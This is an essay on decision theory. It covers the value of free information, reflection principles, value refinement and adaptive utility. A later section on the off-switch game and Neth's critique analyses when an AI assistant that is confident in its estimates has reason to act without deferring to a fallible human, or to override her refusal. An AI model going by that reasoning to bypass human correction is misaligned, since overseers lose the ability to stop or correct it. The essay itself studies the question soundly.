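# When to Reflect on One's Values Before Acting, and When to Trust One's Current Utility Function

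## The question, and the theorem about free information behind it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. For example, a nurse might have until Friday to answer a job offer from a hospital in another town. The job pays more than her current one, but she would lose some evenings with her children. She could accept today, or she could take until Friday to work out how much the money and the evenings matter to her.

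Suppose the nurse were unsure about a fact, such as the night rota, and could settle it with a free phone call. Decision theorists have shown that, under fairly general conditions, she should make the call before deciding. They have said much less about whether she should first examine her own values. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) ask more generally when an agent should treat its current utility function as authoritative and act on it, and when it should pause to refine its values. They answer that pausing has positive expected utility under broad conditions. They model this result on the older theorem about facts, and it is hard to judge without knowing how that theorem works.

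### Utility, expected utility and value uncertainty

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much an agent values it. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard rule is to pick an option with the highest expected utility. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, illustrates the rule with a person deciding whether to take an umbrella in a town with a small risk of umbrella muggers.

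| | Rain (0.2) | Sun (0.7) | Muggers (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it | 1 | −1 | −10 | −1.5 |
| Leave it | −5 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |

Leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, but this result depends heavily on the −5. If this person minded a soaking twice as much, at −10, leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of −2 and she should take it. The better choice changes at −7.5. Even if she knew the exact chance of rain, she might not know whether her utility for a soaking is above or below −7.5.

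That is value uncertainty, which London and Mohseni call "axiological". It is uncertainty about what one values, or how much, rather than about facts. Unlike weakness of will, it can't be helped by more resolve. London and Mohseni credit John Dewey and James Tufts, writing in 1936, with distinguishing the person who knows what is best but fails to do it from the person who cannot yet tell how to reconcile two things she cares about.

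People use the word "reflection" for several activities, and an argument for one may not support another. The nurse might think through the facts, such as by adding up rents and train times she already knows. She might instead try to find out what she already values, by picturing the new job in more detail and noticing that the evenings she would hate to lose are the ones on school nights. This is value refinement, which means specifying one's options and their worth more precisely without adopting new basic commitments. Or she might undergo value change and come to care about something she did not care about before, such as training younger nurses. London and Mohseni confine their results to refinement and set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences. The rest of this section covers Good's theorem, which is about facts.

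### Good's proof

The theorem grew out of a puzzle about probability. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer considered the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. On that view, a horse's chance of winning given only its jockey's name is just as correct as its chance given everything known about the race. The puzzle is why a bettor should prefer the second figure. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Good asked which figure it is better to act on.

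Suppose an agent must pick one of several acts A₁, A₂, … and does not know which of several hypotheses H₁, H₂, … is true. Act Aⱼ has utility uᵢⱼ if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. The agent can choose now, or first run a free experiment with possible results E₁, E₂, … and choose afterwards.

1. If the agent chooses now, its best act has the expected utility
 maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.
2. If it has seen result Eₖ, its probabilities have moved to P(Hᵢ | Eₖ), and the best act by those probabilities is worth
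 maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.
3. Before the experiment the agent does not know which result will come, so it averages over them:
 Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.
 By Bayes's theorem P(Eₖ) P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) equals P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ), which turns the average into
 Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.
4. The value of choosing now can take the same form. Given any hypothesis, the probabilities of the results add up to 1, so splitting the sum in step 1 by result leaves its total alone:
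 maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

The last lines of steps 3 and 4 share an inner sum that depends only on the act and the result. Call it f(j,k). An agent that runs the experiment picks the best act for each result and then adds up. An agent that skips it must add up first and pick one act to serve for every result. Good's lemma is that

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k).

Under each result, the best act for that result does at least as well as the act with the best total. Summing over the results gives the inequality, which means that choosing after seeing the result is, on average, at least as good as choosing before. The two are equally good only if a single act is best whatever the result.

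Neth gives a case small enough to check by hand. Horses A and B are equally likely to win tomorrow. A bet on either pays $1 if the horse wins and loses $2 if it does not, and the bettor may also keep out. Rain and sun are equally likely too, and an accurate forecast is available for nothing. In rain A wins three times in four, and in sun B does. Counting a dollar as one unit of utility, the values of f are:

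| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 1/8 | −5/8 | −1/2 |
| Bet on B | −5/8 | 1/8 | −1/2 |
| Keep out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the forecast, the bettor's best total is 0, from keeping out. With it, she takes the best entry in each column, 1/8 and 1/8, so the forecast is worth a quarter of a dollar. Good's theorem concerns what she should expect beforehand, and an informed choice can still turn out worse. One time in four, she backs the horse that the weather favours and loses $2 she would otherwise have kept.

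Suppose the link with the weather is weaker, so that A wins six times in ten in rain and B six times in ten in sun. A bet on the favoured horse then has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.2. The bettor won't bet whatever the forecast, so the forecast is worth exactly zero. She still learns something true and relevant to the race, but it has no value because neither forecast would change her decision. At these stakes, a forecast would change it only if it raised one horse's chance of winning above two in three.

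### Ramsey's curve

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, presents the theorem graphically. Let p be the probability that horse A wins, and plot the expected utility of the best available act against p. Each act's expected utility is a straight line, and the bettor always takes the highest, so the plot is a convex curve. It falls from 1 to 0 as p goes from 0 to 1/3, stays flat until 2/3, and rises back to 1. A forecast changes p from 1/2 to one of two probabilities that average 1/2. The bettor's expected utility with the forecast is the height at 1/2 of the straight line joining the curve at those two probabilities. This line is never below the curve there, because the curve is convex. The value of the forecast is the gap between the line and the curve at 1/2. The gap is 1/4 if the two probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, but zero if they are 0.4 and 0.6, because the curve is flat between them.

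Some forty years before Good, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had drawn much the same figure in two manuscript pages, which reached print as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. He treated a special case in which there is one unknown proposition and the agent sets the levels of continuous variables, as a bettor does who can choose any stake. He wrote φ(p) for the advantage the agent expects, acting as well as it can, when the proposition has probability p, and argued that φ curves upward everywhere. Finding out whether some other proposition K is true will move p to r with probability k, or to s with probability 1 − k. The gain is then

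k φ(r) + (1 − k) φ(s) − φ(p),

which is positive unless p, r and s are all equal, in other words unless K is irrelevant. Ramsey's curve has no flat stretch because an agent who can adjust a stake by a penny will adjust it to any relevant news. The zero in the horse race comes from having only three options. The nurse has two, so a good deal of what she could learn about the job would leave her answer where it was.

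The theorem had other forerunners besides Ramsey. Torsell finds a closely related argument about repeated bets in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who probably spent time with Ramsey's circle in Cambridge while working on it. L. J. Savage proved a version of the theorem in 1954.

### The conditions

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion plainly false and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. The proof has four main assumptions.

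| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The evidence costs nothing | Fees, delay, the effort of taking it in, distress at the news |
| Act-state independence: choosing an act does not alter the probabilities of the states of the world | Acts that help to bring a state about, or that are themselves evidence of it |
| Updating by conditional probability: on learning E the agent will move to P(H \| E), choose the best act by that standard, and is certain of both | Foreseen bias, tampering or self-sabotage |
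| Well-behaved priors: one probability function that totals 1 and stays additive over infinitely many cases | Ranges in place of exact probabilities, and "improper" priors with no finite total |

The theorem's condition that information is free is the one that fails every day. As Neth remarks, nobody thinks a driver should deliberate at length before braking for a red light.

Gathering the evidence must also leave the situation undisturbed. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello routine in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether he is sure it is dry, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. Other people can also disturb the situation. London and Mohseni cite Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 result that when someone gets information, the reactions of others can leave people worse off.

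To show why the updating condition matters, Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain. The worm will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he should decline the experiment. A compulsive loser should decline it too, because he would draw the right conclusion from the evidence and then pick the worst act available. The same problem arises when people have milder, more realistic doubts about their own updating.

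How much act-state independence matters depends on how one calculates expected utility. Good worked in Savage's theory, where the states have the same probabilities whichever act the agent considers. In the theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, the agent weighs outcomes by their probability *given that it performs the act*, so an act can score well merely because it is evidence of a good outcome. Skyrms uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to show that Good's theorem can fail in Jeffrey's theory. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise; a transparent box holds $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time. By Jeffrey's calculation, taking only the opaque box is worth $600,000 and taking both is worth $401,000. Now someone offers the player a free look inside the opaque box, and the predictor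 is just as reliable about players who look. Once she has looked, she will know what the box holds and will take both boxes, whatever she saw. Looking is therefore worth only $401,000, and by Jeffrey's rule she should turn it down. London and Mohseni build their model in Jeffrey's framework, so they cannot simply carry Good's theorem over from Savage's.

London and Mohseni credit Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld with showing in 2008 that the guarantee can fail for improper priors, for priors that are not additive over infinitely many cases, and for agents with imprecise probabilities. The failures of additivity do not arise with only finitely many states, as in the horse race.

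### The reflection principle for beliefs

Good's proof assumes more about updating than the conclusion needs. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 a weaker link between present and future opinion, which he named Reflection. If P₀ is an agent's probability function now and P₁ the one it will have later, then for any proposition A

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

Supposing that she will be 70 per cent confident of rain tomorrow, the agent should be 70 per cent confident today. Despite its name, the principle is about trusting one's later beliefs, whether or not they come from thinking things over. Averaging over the possible values of r gives an often more useful result, that the agent's present probability equals the probability she expects to have later. The bettor satisfies this because her 1/2 for horse A is the average of the 3/4 and the 1/4 that she might hold after the forecast.

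The picture of the convex curve requires only this. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extended Good's result to agents whose evidence doesn't make them certain of anything, and Skyrms then dropped nearly every other assumption about how the beliefs change. If the agent's present beliefs fit a suitable version of Reflection, the expected utility of choosing later is at least that of choosing now. For Skyrms, regarding a coming change of belief as learning means satisfying Reflection. He includes cases where the agent observes nothing and only thinks about the subject, hoping for an insight, so the theorem covers the nurse adding up rents, provided she trusts her arithmetic.

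Not everyone accepts Reflection as a requirement of rationality. Replying to critics, van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of their examples resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would impair his judgement. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher denies that rationality requires the principle, but he argues that under suitable conditions it is irrational to actually make a shift in belief that violates it.

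### What happens when the utilities move

Every version of the theorem so far holds the utility function fixed. Neth states this assumption explicitly, and Good uses the same values of uᵢⱼ in steps 1 and 2, changing only the probabilities.

The calculation can go badly wrong if the utilities can change too. Suppose the nurse now rates accepting the job at 5 and staying put at 4. She expects that after a week's thought she will still rate staying put at 4, but will rate accepting at either 7 or 5, with equal probability. The expected rating of her best option would rise from 5 to 6, so the week appears to be worth 1. But she takes the job in every case, and by Good's reasoning, thought that could not change her choice should be worth nothing. The apparent gain comes entirely from the expected rise in her ratings, and by the same calculation a drug that made her more enthusiastic about everything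 would also appear worthwhile.

One way out is to treat discovering one's values as learning a fact. Good made a similar move when he argued that consulting what one already knows is a kind of observation, like looking something up in a record. If the nurse's true ratings were already stored in her mind, she could look them up and the theorem would apply. London and Mohseni consider a harder case, in which the agent divides an option into versions she had never told apart and has to value each for the first time. For that she needs a principle that ties what she values now to what she expects to value later, as Reflection does for belief, and London and Mohseni adopt one. Good's theorem doesn't establish whether an agent has reason to accept such a principle about itself.

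## Counterexamples: when the results of reflection cannot be trusted

London and Mohseni consider an agent that divides an act into more specific versions, or refined acts. They prove that doing so has positive expected value under two conditions. The first, the refinement reflection principle, is that the act's present value equals the value the agent expects it to have after refinement, when its value is a weighted average of the values of its versions. The second is that the agent thinks it possible that the versions differ in value. Neither condition requires refinement to improve the agent's estimate of what an option is worth, so an agent can meet both even when its reflection produces only noise. They discuss several limits of their results, such as the resources that reflection takes and the assumption of common knowledge between players, but not unreliable reflection.

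### A week of noise

Suppose the nurse could take the new job on either day shifts or night shifts, but has not yet considered the two versions separately. Each version is truly worth 10 to her, and she values the job at 10 now. Staying put is worth 9. If she spends the week reflecting, she will come to rate each version at either 14 or 6, depending only on her mood, as if she tossed a separate fair coin for each.

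This example meets both conditions. Her expected rating for each version is 10, the same as her present value for the job, and there is a 50% chance that the two ratings will differ.

| Ratings of the two versions | Probability | Her choice | Her rating of it | Its true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 14 | 1/4 | Either version | 14 | 10 |
| One 14, one 6 | 1/2 | The version rated 14 | 14 | 10 |
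| Both 6 | 1/4 | Staying put | 9 | 9 |
| Average | | | 12.75 | 9.75 |

The week gains her 2.75 by her own ratings but loses her 0.25 in true worth, because one time in four she gives up the better option and the rest of the time she does no better than before. London and Mohseni's proof relies on the fact that the larger of two unequal numbers exceeds any weighted average of them, so an agent that can pick the better version expects to gain. But this also holds for random numbers. Decision analysts call a similar effect the optimizer's curse, in which the top option in a noisy ranking has probably been rated too high.

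A stronger condition rules the example out. Write Vᵢ for the true worth of version i and uᵢ for the rating she will give it. She must now have

E[Vᵢ | u₁, u₂] = uᵢ.

In words, if she supposes that reflection will lead her to rate a version at u, she must now expect that version to be worth u. The nurse fails this test because, even if she supposes that she will rate day shifts at 14, she expects them to be worth 10. An agent that passes the test, and knows what its other options are worth, can count the theorem's gain as a real gain. It will pick whichever option it rates highest after reflecting, and, given that rating, it now expects the option to be worth exactly that much. Van Fraassen's Reflection has this conditional form for beliefs, whereas the refinement reflection principle constrains only the average rating.

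Most real reflection is neither perfect nor pure noise. Suppose the two versions may really differ, so that each is worth 14 or 6 with equal chance, and the nurse gets each one wrong with probability e. If she acts on her ratings, she can expect

¾(14 − 8e) + ¼ × 9 = 12.75 − 6e.

This beats the 10 she would get by accepting today as long as e is below 11/24, or about 46 per cent. Pure noise would make e one half, so her reflection can be quite poor and still be worth having. If she remembered on Friday how often she gets such things wrong, she could lower a rating of 14 to 14 − 8e and raise a rating of 6 to 6 + 8e. She would then never expect to do worse than 10, even with pure noise, because the loss comes from taking the ratings at face value.

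### Is there a true worth to get wrong?

One could object that the example assumes each version of the job is worth 10 whatever the nurse concludes about it. Perhaps values have no truth beyond what reflection settles. If so, once she rates day shifts at 14, they are worth 14 to her, and the gain of 2.75 is real.

This is plausible for some choices. Someone torn between two very different careers may have no ranking of them to discover. But the reply is awkward for London and Mohseni, because refinement, as they describe it, starts from commitments the agent already has, and a rating can fit those commitments well or badly. They also want agents to treat their utilities as hypotheses, which can be false, and they warn that an unrefined perspective may not reflect the agent's "ultimate interests", which she can be mistaken about.

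The reply also implies that noise is desirable. If the nurse's moods varied more, so that she rated each version at either 18 or 2, her average rating would still be 10, but the apparent gain would rise from 2.75 to 5.75. If ratings made themselves true, that larger gain would be real, and she would do well to reflect in whatever state made her judgements most erratic.

A defender could say that only stable ratings count, meaning those that would survive further reflection. This seems right, but the original problem returns. The nurse's rating after one week can differ from the one she would eventually settle on, which now takes the place of true worth in the table. The refinement reflection principle does not guarantee that a week's thought will bring her closer to that settled rating.

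### Ann's reasons for not looking

The same difficulty arises for beliefs, where mistakes are easier to define. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth (2023) argues that an agent who is unsure how it will react to evidence can be rationally required to refuse that evidence, even when it is free and relevant. Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will update by conditional probability, and Neth calls an agent who lacks this certainty "modest".

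In his example, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline to bet. She can decide now or after seeing the first toss. The tosses are independent, so an ideal reasoner would decline to bet either way. But Ann thinks there is a probability ε that she would commit the gambler's fallacy after seeing the first toss, becoming 90 per cent confident that the second would land the other way. She would then make a bet whose expected value, by her current probabilities, is ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5 dollars. Looking at the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, and she should decide without looking.

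Ann satisfies the averaged form of Reflection because her current credence in heads on the second toss is 1/2, and the credences she might hold after committing the fallacy, 0.1 and 0.9, also average 1/2. By her later estimate, the bet would be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.7, so looking would appear to gain her 0.7ε. As with the nurse, the average guarantees a gain only by the later self's estimate.

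The information in that example is useless to Ann at best. Neth therefore gives another in which it would help a good reasoner. This time the coin has an unknown bias, and seeing heads on the first toss should raise Ann's probability for heads on the second to 2/3. She has these options:

| Option | If right | If wrong | Expected value after one informative toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
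| Small bet on the side that came up | $1 | −$1 | 1/3 |
| Large bet on the side that came up | $2 | −$10 | −2 |

If Ann updates correctly, she makes the small bet. With probability ε she will overreact, become 90 per cent confident that the same side will come up again, and make the large bet. Looking is then worth

⅓(1 − ε) − 2ε,

which is negative when ε is above 1/7. (At exactly 90 per cent the two bets tie at 0.8 by her later reckoning, so Ann must be slightly more confident than that, or break the tie towards the larger stake.)

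Ann does not reason badly in either example. She only thinks that she might, and Neth argues that she would be unreasonable to rule it out. Whether she will update correctly is an empirical matter, and a stroke or a drug could prevent it. She can plan to update correctly and still doubt that she will, much as a runner can plan to finish a 10-kilometre race while admitting that she may not. Neth also cites psychological research on the gambler's fallacy, and Ann has no obvious reason to think she is immune to the fallacy. He uses the argument to explain ordinary habits, such as why he prefers not to know a student's name while grading a paper.

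He proposes a general measure of the value of information for modest agents rather than concluding that they should always stay ignorant. The measure is the expected utility, *by the agent's present probabilities*, of the option the agent expects to choose after learning, minus the expected utility of the best option now. For an agent that is certain of updating correctly, the measure agrees with Good's.

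### Does the argument carry over to values?

Neth holds Ann's utility function fixed throughout, so his result does not apply directly to reflection on values. It is hard to extend mainly because Ann can identify her mistake in advance. She already has a probability for the second toss given the first, and she can see that 90 per cent would be wrong. The nurse has no such standard for options she has never told apart. In London and Mohseni's model, the agent cannot evaluate the refined acts before refinement. The nurse has no rating for night shifts today, so she can't yet say that a rating of 14 would be an error.

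But she may know a lot about how she forms ratings. She might think that she always wants to leave her job after a bad shift, or that she is easily won over by whoever spoke to her last. To apply Neth's argument, she needs only an expectation of how much an option will be worth *given* that she comes to rate it at u in such circumstances. London and Mohseni's agent already has a probability distribution over the ratings it might reach, so this expectation is only a small addition. The argument applies to anyone who has such expectations and accepts that a rating can be wrong, which excludes someone who believes that her ratings make themselves true.

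How much doubt should stop the nurse depends on how bad her mistakes could be. Suppose each version is really worth 14 or 6, and her week produces pure noise with probability ε and correct ratings otherwise. She can then expect 12.75 − 3ε, which is above 10 as long as ε is below 11/12. Ann's threshold for refusing to look is much lower, at a 1/7 probability of error, because one of her options is a bet that can lose ten times what the small bet can win. The nurse has no comparably bad option. If reflection might lead her to sell her house or leave her family, a small chance of distorted judgement would matter much more.

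### Total trust in a later self

The condition E[Vᵢ | u₁, u₂] = uᵢ is sufficient, but stricter than the nurse needs if she only wants to know whether to let her later self decide. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) look for a weaker condition under which one should defer to an "expert", meaning anyone whose opinions ought to guide one's own. Under van Fraassen's principle, one's later self is such an expert.

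Dorst and colleagues begin with experts who are unsure that they deserve deference. For such experts, the Reflection principle contradicts itself. Let A be the proposition that the expert's probabilities are exactly p. Supposing that they are p, one's own probability for A should be 1. But Reflection requires one to adopt the expert's probability for A, which is below 1 if the expert is at all unsure what the expert's opinions are. A common repair, New Reflection, uses the probabilities the expert would have on learning that p is the expert's opinion. According to Dorst and colleagues, this is too weak, since it allows someone to defer to a person she regards as an anti-expert.

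Their alternative, total trust, means preferring to make any decision by the expert's opinions instead of one's own. For any quantity X and any threshold t, it requires

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t.

In *Deference done better*, Dorst and colleagues sum up their view as "deferring opinions is deferring decisions". They also show that deferring to an expert in this sense is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own.

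Applying this to values requires treating an option's worth as a quantity that the later self estimates. The nurse in the noise example fails the test because, even supposing that she will rate day shifts at 14 or more, she expects them to be worth only 10. She also fails the accuracy test, because her ratings on Friday will be off by 4 whatever happens, while her present estimate is exactly right.

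A later self can deserve trust without being exactly right. Suppose there is only one version of the job, staying put is worth 11.5, and on Friday the nurse is equally likely to rate the job at 6, 12 or 15.

| Friday's rating | What she now expects the job to be worth, given that rating | Friday's choice | Expected worth of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Stay | 11.5 |
| 12 | 11 | Take the job | 11 |
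| 15 | 16 | Take the job | 16 |

She would correct two of these ratings if she could, and in the middle row she expects Friday's choice to be slightly wrong. Yet the inequality holds for the worth of the job at every threshold. If she decided today, she would stay, which is worth 11.5, while letting her Friday self decide is worth 12.83 on average. If she had more options on Friday, the inequality would also have to hold for the differences in worth between them, because she could trust herself to judge the job as a whole and still be very bad at comparing day shifts with night shifts.

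So it can make sense for the nurse to bind herself to her later decision without being ready to accept every judgement behind it, even if her later self will also doubt how well it has reflected. But when she binds herself, she must expect her later estimates to be better. Expecting to feel surer on Friday is not enough, since Ann feels surer after committing the gambler's fallacy.

### Desire reflection

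In a 2008 paper, "No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory", Frank Arntzenius proposed a principle he called desire reflection. Roughly, a rational agent should not be able to foresee that its future preferences will conflict with its current ones. If the nurse is certain that on Friday she will prefer the job to staying put, she should prefer it today. This simple form has an advantage over London and Mohseni's principle because it compares only the order of her preferences, so it needs no common scale for today's ratings and Friday's. London and Mohseni say that their principle satisfies a related constraint from Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, which is that rational agents should not expect their preference rankings to change as they become aware of new possibilities.

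Arntzenius used desire reflection to argue against evidential decision theory, which follows Jeffrey's rule. A player in Newcomb's problem who uses this rule violates desire reflection, because she prefers to take one box now but foresees that she would prefer both if she looked inside. Evidential decision theorists can reply that players who take one box leave with more money on average, and that the foreseen change of preference is a good reason not to look.

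The most obvious objection is again the case of Ulysses, who rightly refuses to want now what the Sirens will make him want. The usual answer is to limit the principle to changes that come from learning something. Philosophers have a fairly clear account of learning for beliefs, but applying this limit to values would first require deciding which changes of mind count as learning, and the principle was supposed to help with that decision.

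Elizabeth Harman described a subtler case in 2009. If a teenager has a baby, she will probably love the child and be glad she did not wait. She can know this before deciding, and her later preference need not be confused or ill-informed, but she may still have good reason to wait. Her later preference depends on an attachment she does not have yet, so it reflects a change in her values rather than a refinement of them.

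Another problem arises when a person cannot rank her options. In "Take the Sugar" (2010), Caspar Hare imagines someone who has no preference between two very different prizes, even if a dollar is added to one of them. A coin toss decides which prize goes into which of two closed boxes, and the right-hand box also gets a dollar. It seems sensible to choose the box with the dollar. But the chooser knows that if she saw inside the boxes, she would have no preference between them. It is reasonable for her to prefer the right-hand box now and to have no preference after looking, which suggests that people need not always defer to their later selves, even fully informed ones. This matters for reflection on values because people often reflect when they can't rank their options.

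Desire reflection does not help with the noise example either. The nurse is not certain which option she will prefer on Friday, so its simple form does not apply to her. A version that compares today's ratings with the average of Friday's would not rule out the noise, and neither does London and Mohseni's principle.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI system would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In the game, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act at once, which is worth U to the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the act and defer to the human, who knows more and either allows the act, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

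Suppose the act is worth +10 or −8 with equal chance. Acting at once has an expected utility of ½ × 10 − ½ × 8, or 1. If the robot waits and the human never makes a mistake, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth ½ × 10, or 5. Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e in either case. Waiting is then worth

½ × 10(1 − e) − ½ × 8e = 5 − 9e,

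which is more than 1 only if e is below 4/9. A human who answers at random, with e at one half, makes waiting worth 0.5, which is less than acting without her.

The threshold has a simple general form. Let G be the expected gain from the act, meaning the probability that it is good times the average benefit if it is, and let L be the expected loss, worked out in the same way. Here G is 5 and L is 4. If the robot would otherwise act, deferring to the human saves it (1 − e)L and costs it eG. So deferring is better when

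e < L / (G + L).

An agent with little to fear from acting should therefore defer only to a very reliable judge.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the act is good or bad. They compare this result to the theorem about free information. The advantage of waiting is the smaller of G and L, which is 4 in the example. If the robot is certain what the act is worth, it gains nothing by waiting for a perfectly rational human and loses by waiting for an imperfect one.

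They also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows the act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 8, she wrongly stops an act worth 10 about 22 per cent of the time, and an act worth 1 about 47 per cent of the time. If the robot's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

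Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is how fast the human's probability of allowing the act rises with the act's worth, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Waiting is better when the robot is uncertain enough, and the human responsive enough, to make up for that loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a very poor judge. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

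The judge must also know what the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The code works on only one of two versions of the operating system. The user knows which version she has but cannot see the code, while the assistant can see the code but does not know her version. If the assistant always asks before running it, a user with the old version should always refuse, since the wrong code would crash her computer, and so she also refuses code that would have worked. In such games an assistant can sometimes do better by not asking, even though the user is perfectly rational. A person's later self can be in this user's position. If the nurse has just spent a day on the new ward, by Friday she may have thought longer about the job but remember less of what it was like.

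### Deferring is not the same as listening

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the game gives much less assurance than it seems to. His example is Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40. If Rob asks and Alice answers correctly, she says yes nine times in ten, for an average of 45, so asking is worth 40.5. The advantage of asking is only 0.5 because Rob was already confident. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth

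0.9 × 45(1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5ε = 40.5 − 41ε,

and Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2 per cent. The rule L/(G + L) gives the same figure, with G at 40.5 and L at 0.5. For any error rate above zero, Neth notes, one can construct a similar case by making Rob more confident still.

This can happen even if Alice is careful. Rob might mishear her, she might have a strategic reason to mislead him, or she might deceive herself about what she wants. The last possibility matters most for reflection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for error, but their human makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, whereas Neth gives Alice the same error rate at every stake.

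Neth accepts that it is in a sense rational for Rob not to defer to someone who could be wrong, but points out that the outcome then depends entirely on Rob's initial beliefs. The game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If Alice can err, they have to specify Rob's beliefs about those preferences correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard. An overconfident Rob will treat her refusal as a probable mistake. People can dismiss their own second thoughts in the same way, so someone too sure of her current utility function will conclude, correctly given her beliefs, that she has little reason to question it.

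Rob meets every condition of Good's theorem in this example, yet he should not defer. Neth explains that deferring is different from learning. Deferring gives Rob information, but it also takes away his option of hearing Alice refuse and booking anyway. If he could hear her answer and then decide for himself, he could never expect to lose by it. With an error rate of 2 per cent, hearing her answer leaves him with the same 40 as before, because he would book either way. Being bound by her answer is worth 39.68.

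Pausing to reflect on one's values is closer to deferring to the result than to listening to it. On Friday the nurse will choose by the ratings she has then, and she is unlikely to treat them as reports from a source with a known error rate, because they will be her own opinions. To get some of the benefit of listening, she would have to decide today how she will use the result. For instance, she might resolve to turn the job down only if she rates it worse on two separate evenings. If her ratings were pure noise and independent from one evening to the next, this rule would cut her chance of wrongly turning it down from 1/4 to 1/16.

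## Models of an agent that does not know its own utility function

The agent in London and Mohseni's model accepts whatever ratings its reflection produces, so pure noise can look like a gain. An older group of models treats the utility function as a fact the agent does not know. This agent can gather evidence about what it values and discount evidence it has reason to distrust.

The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed this idea in the 1970s under the name "adaptive utility". Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out in *Adaptive Utility* that standard decision theory lets people revise their probabilities when they get new information, but not their utilities. Houlding (2008) later worked out the theory's foundations in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*. He quotes Herbert Simon's remark that an organism "does not know how well it likes cheese until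 it has eaten cheese".

### Learning one's tastes by trying things

The agent starts with a list of candidate utility functions u(· | θ), one for each value of an unknown parameter θ, which Houlding calls its "state of mind". It gives each candidate a probability and rates an option r by the average

Σ P(θ) u(r | θ).

After each experience, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes's theorem and rates its options again. The evidence may be as simple as whether the agent liked an outcome more or less than it expected to.

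Houlding's main example is a woman choosing a fruit for lunch, who has eaten many apples but never a banana. An apple is worth 1 to her. In one version, she thinks a banana is worth 1.5 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, which averages 0.9. If she will make this choice only once, she should take the apple. But suppose she will make it at three lunches, and eating one banana would settle how much she likes them. Three apples are worth 3. Starting with a banana is worth

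0.9 + 2 × (0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 3.3.

She gives up 0.1 at the first lunch and expects to gain 0.2 at each later one, so she should begin with the fruit she currently rates lower. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe this kind of experiment as an investment whose return is information. In a one-off decision there is no later choice to benefit, so the best option is the same as under an ordinary utility function with the averaged values. The nurse could therefore learn by trying the new job only if the hospital offered her a trial week, or if she could leave without losing much.

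The advantage also depends on how much she learns from one banana. If she gets the right impression from it only seven times in ten, starting with a banana is worth about 3.02, barely more than three apples are worth.

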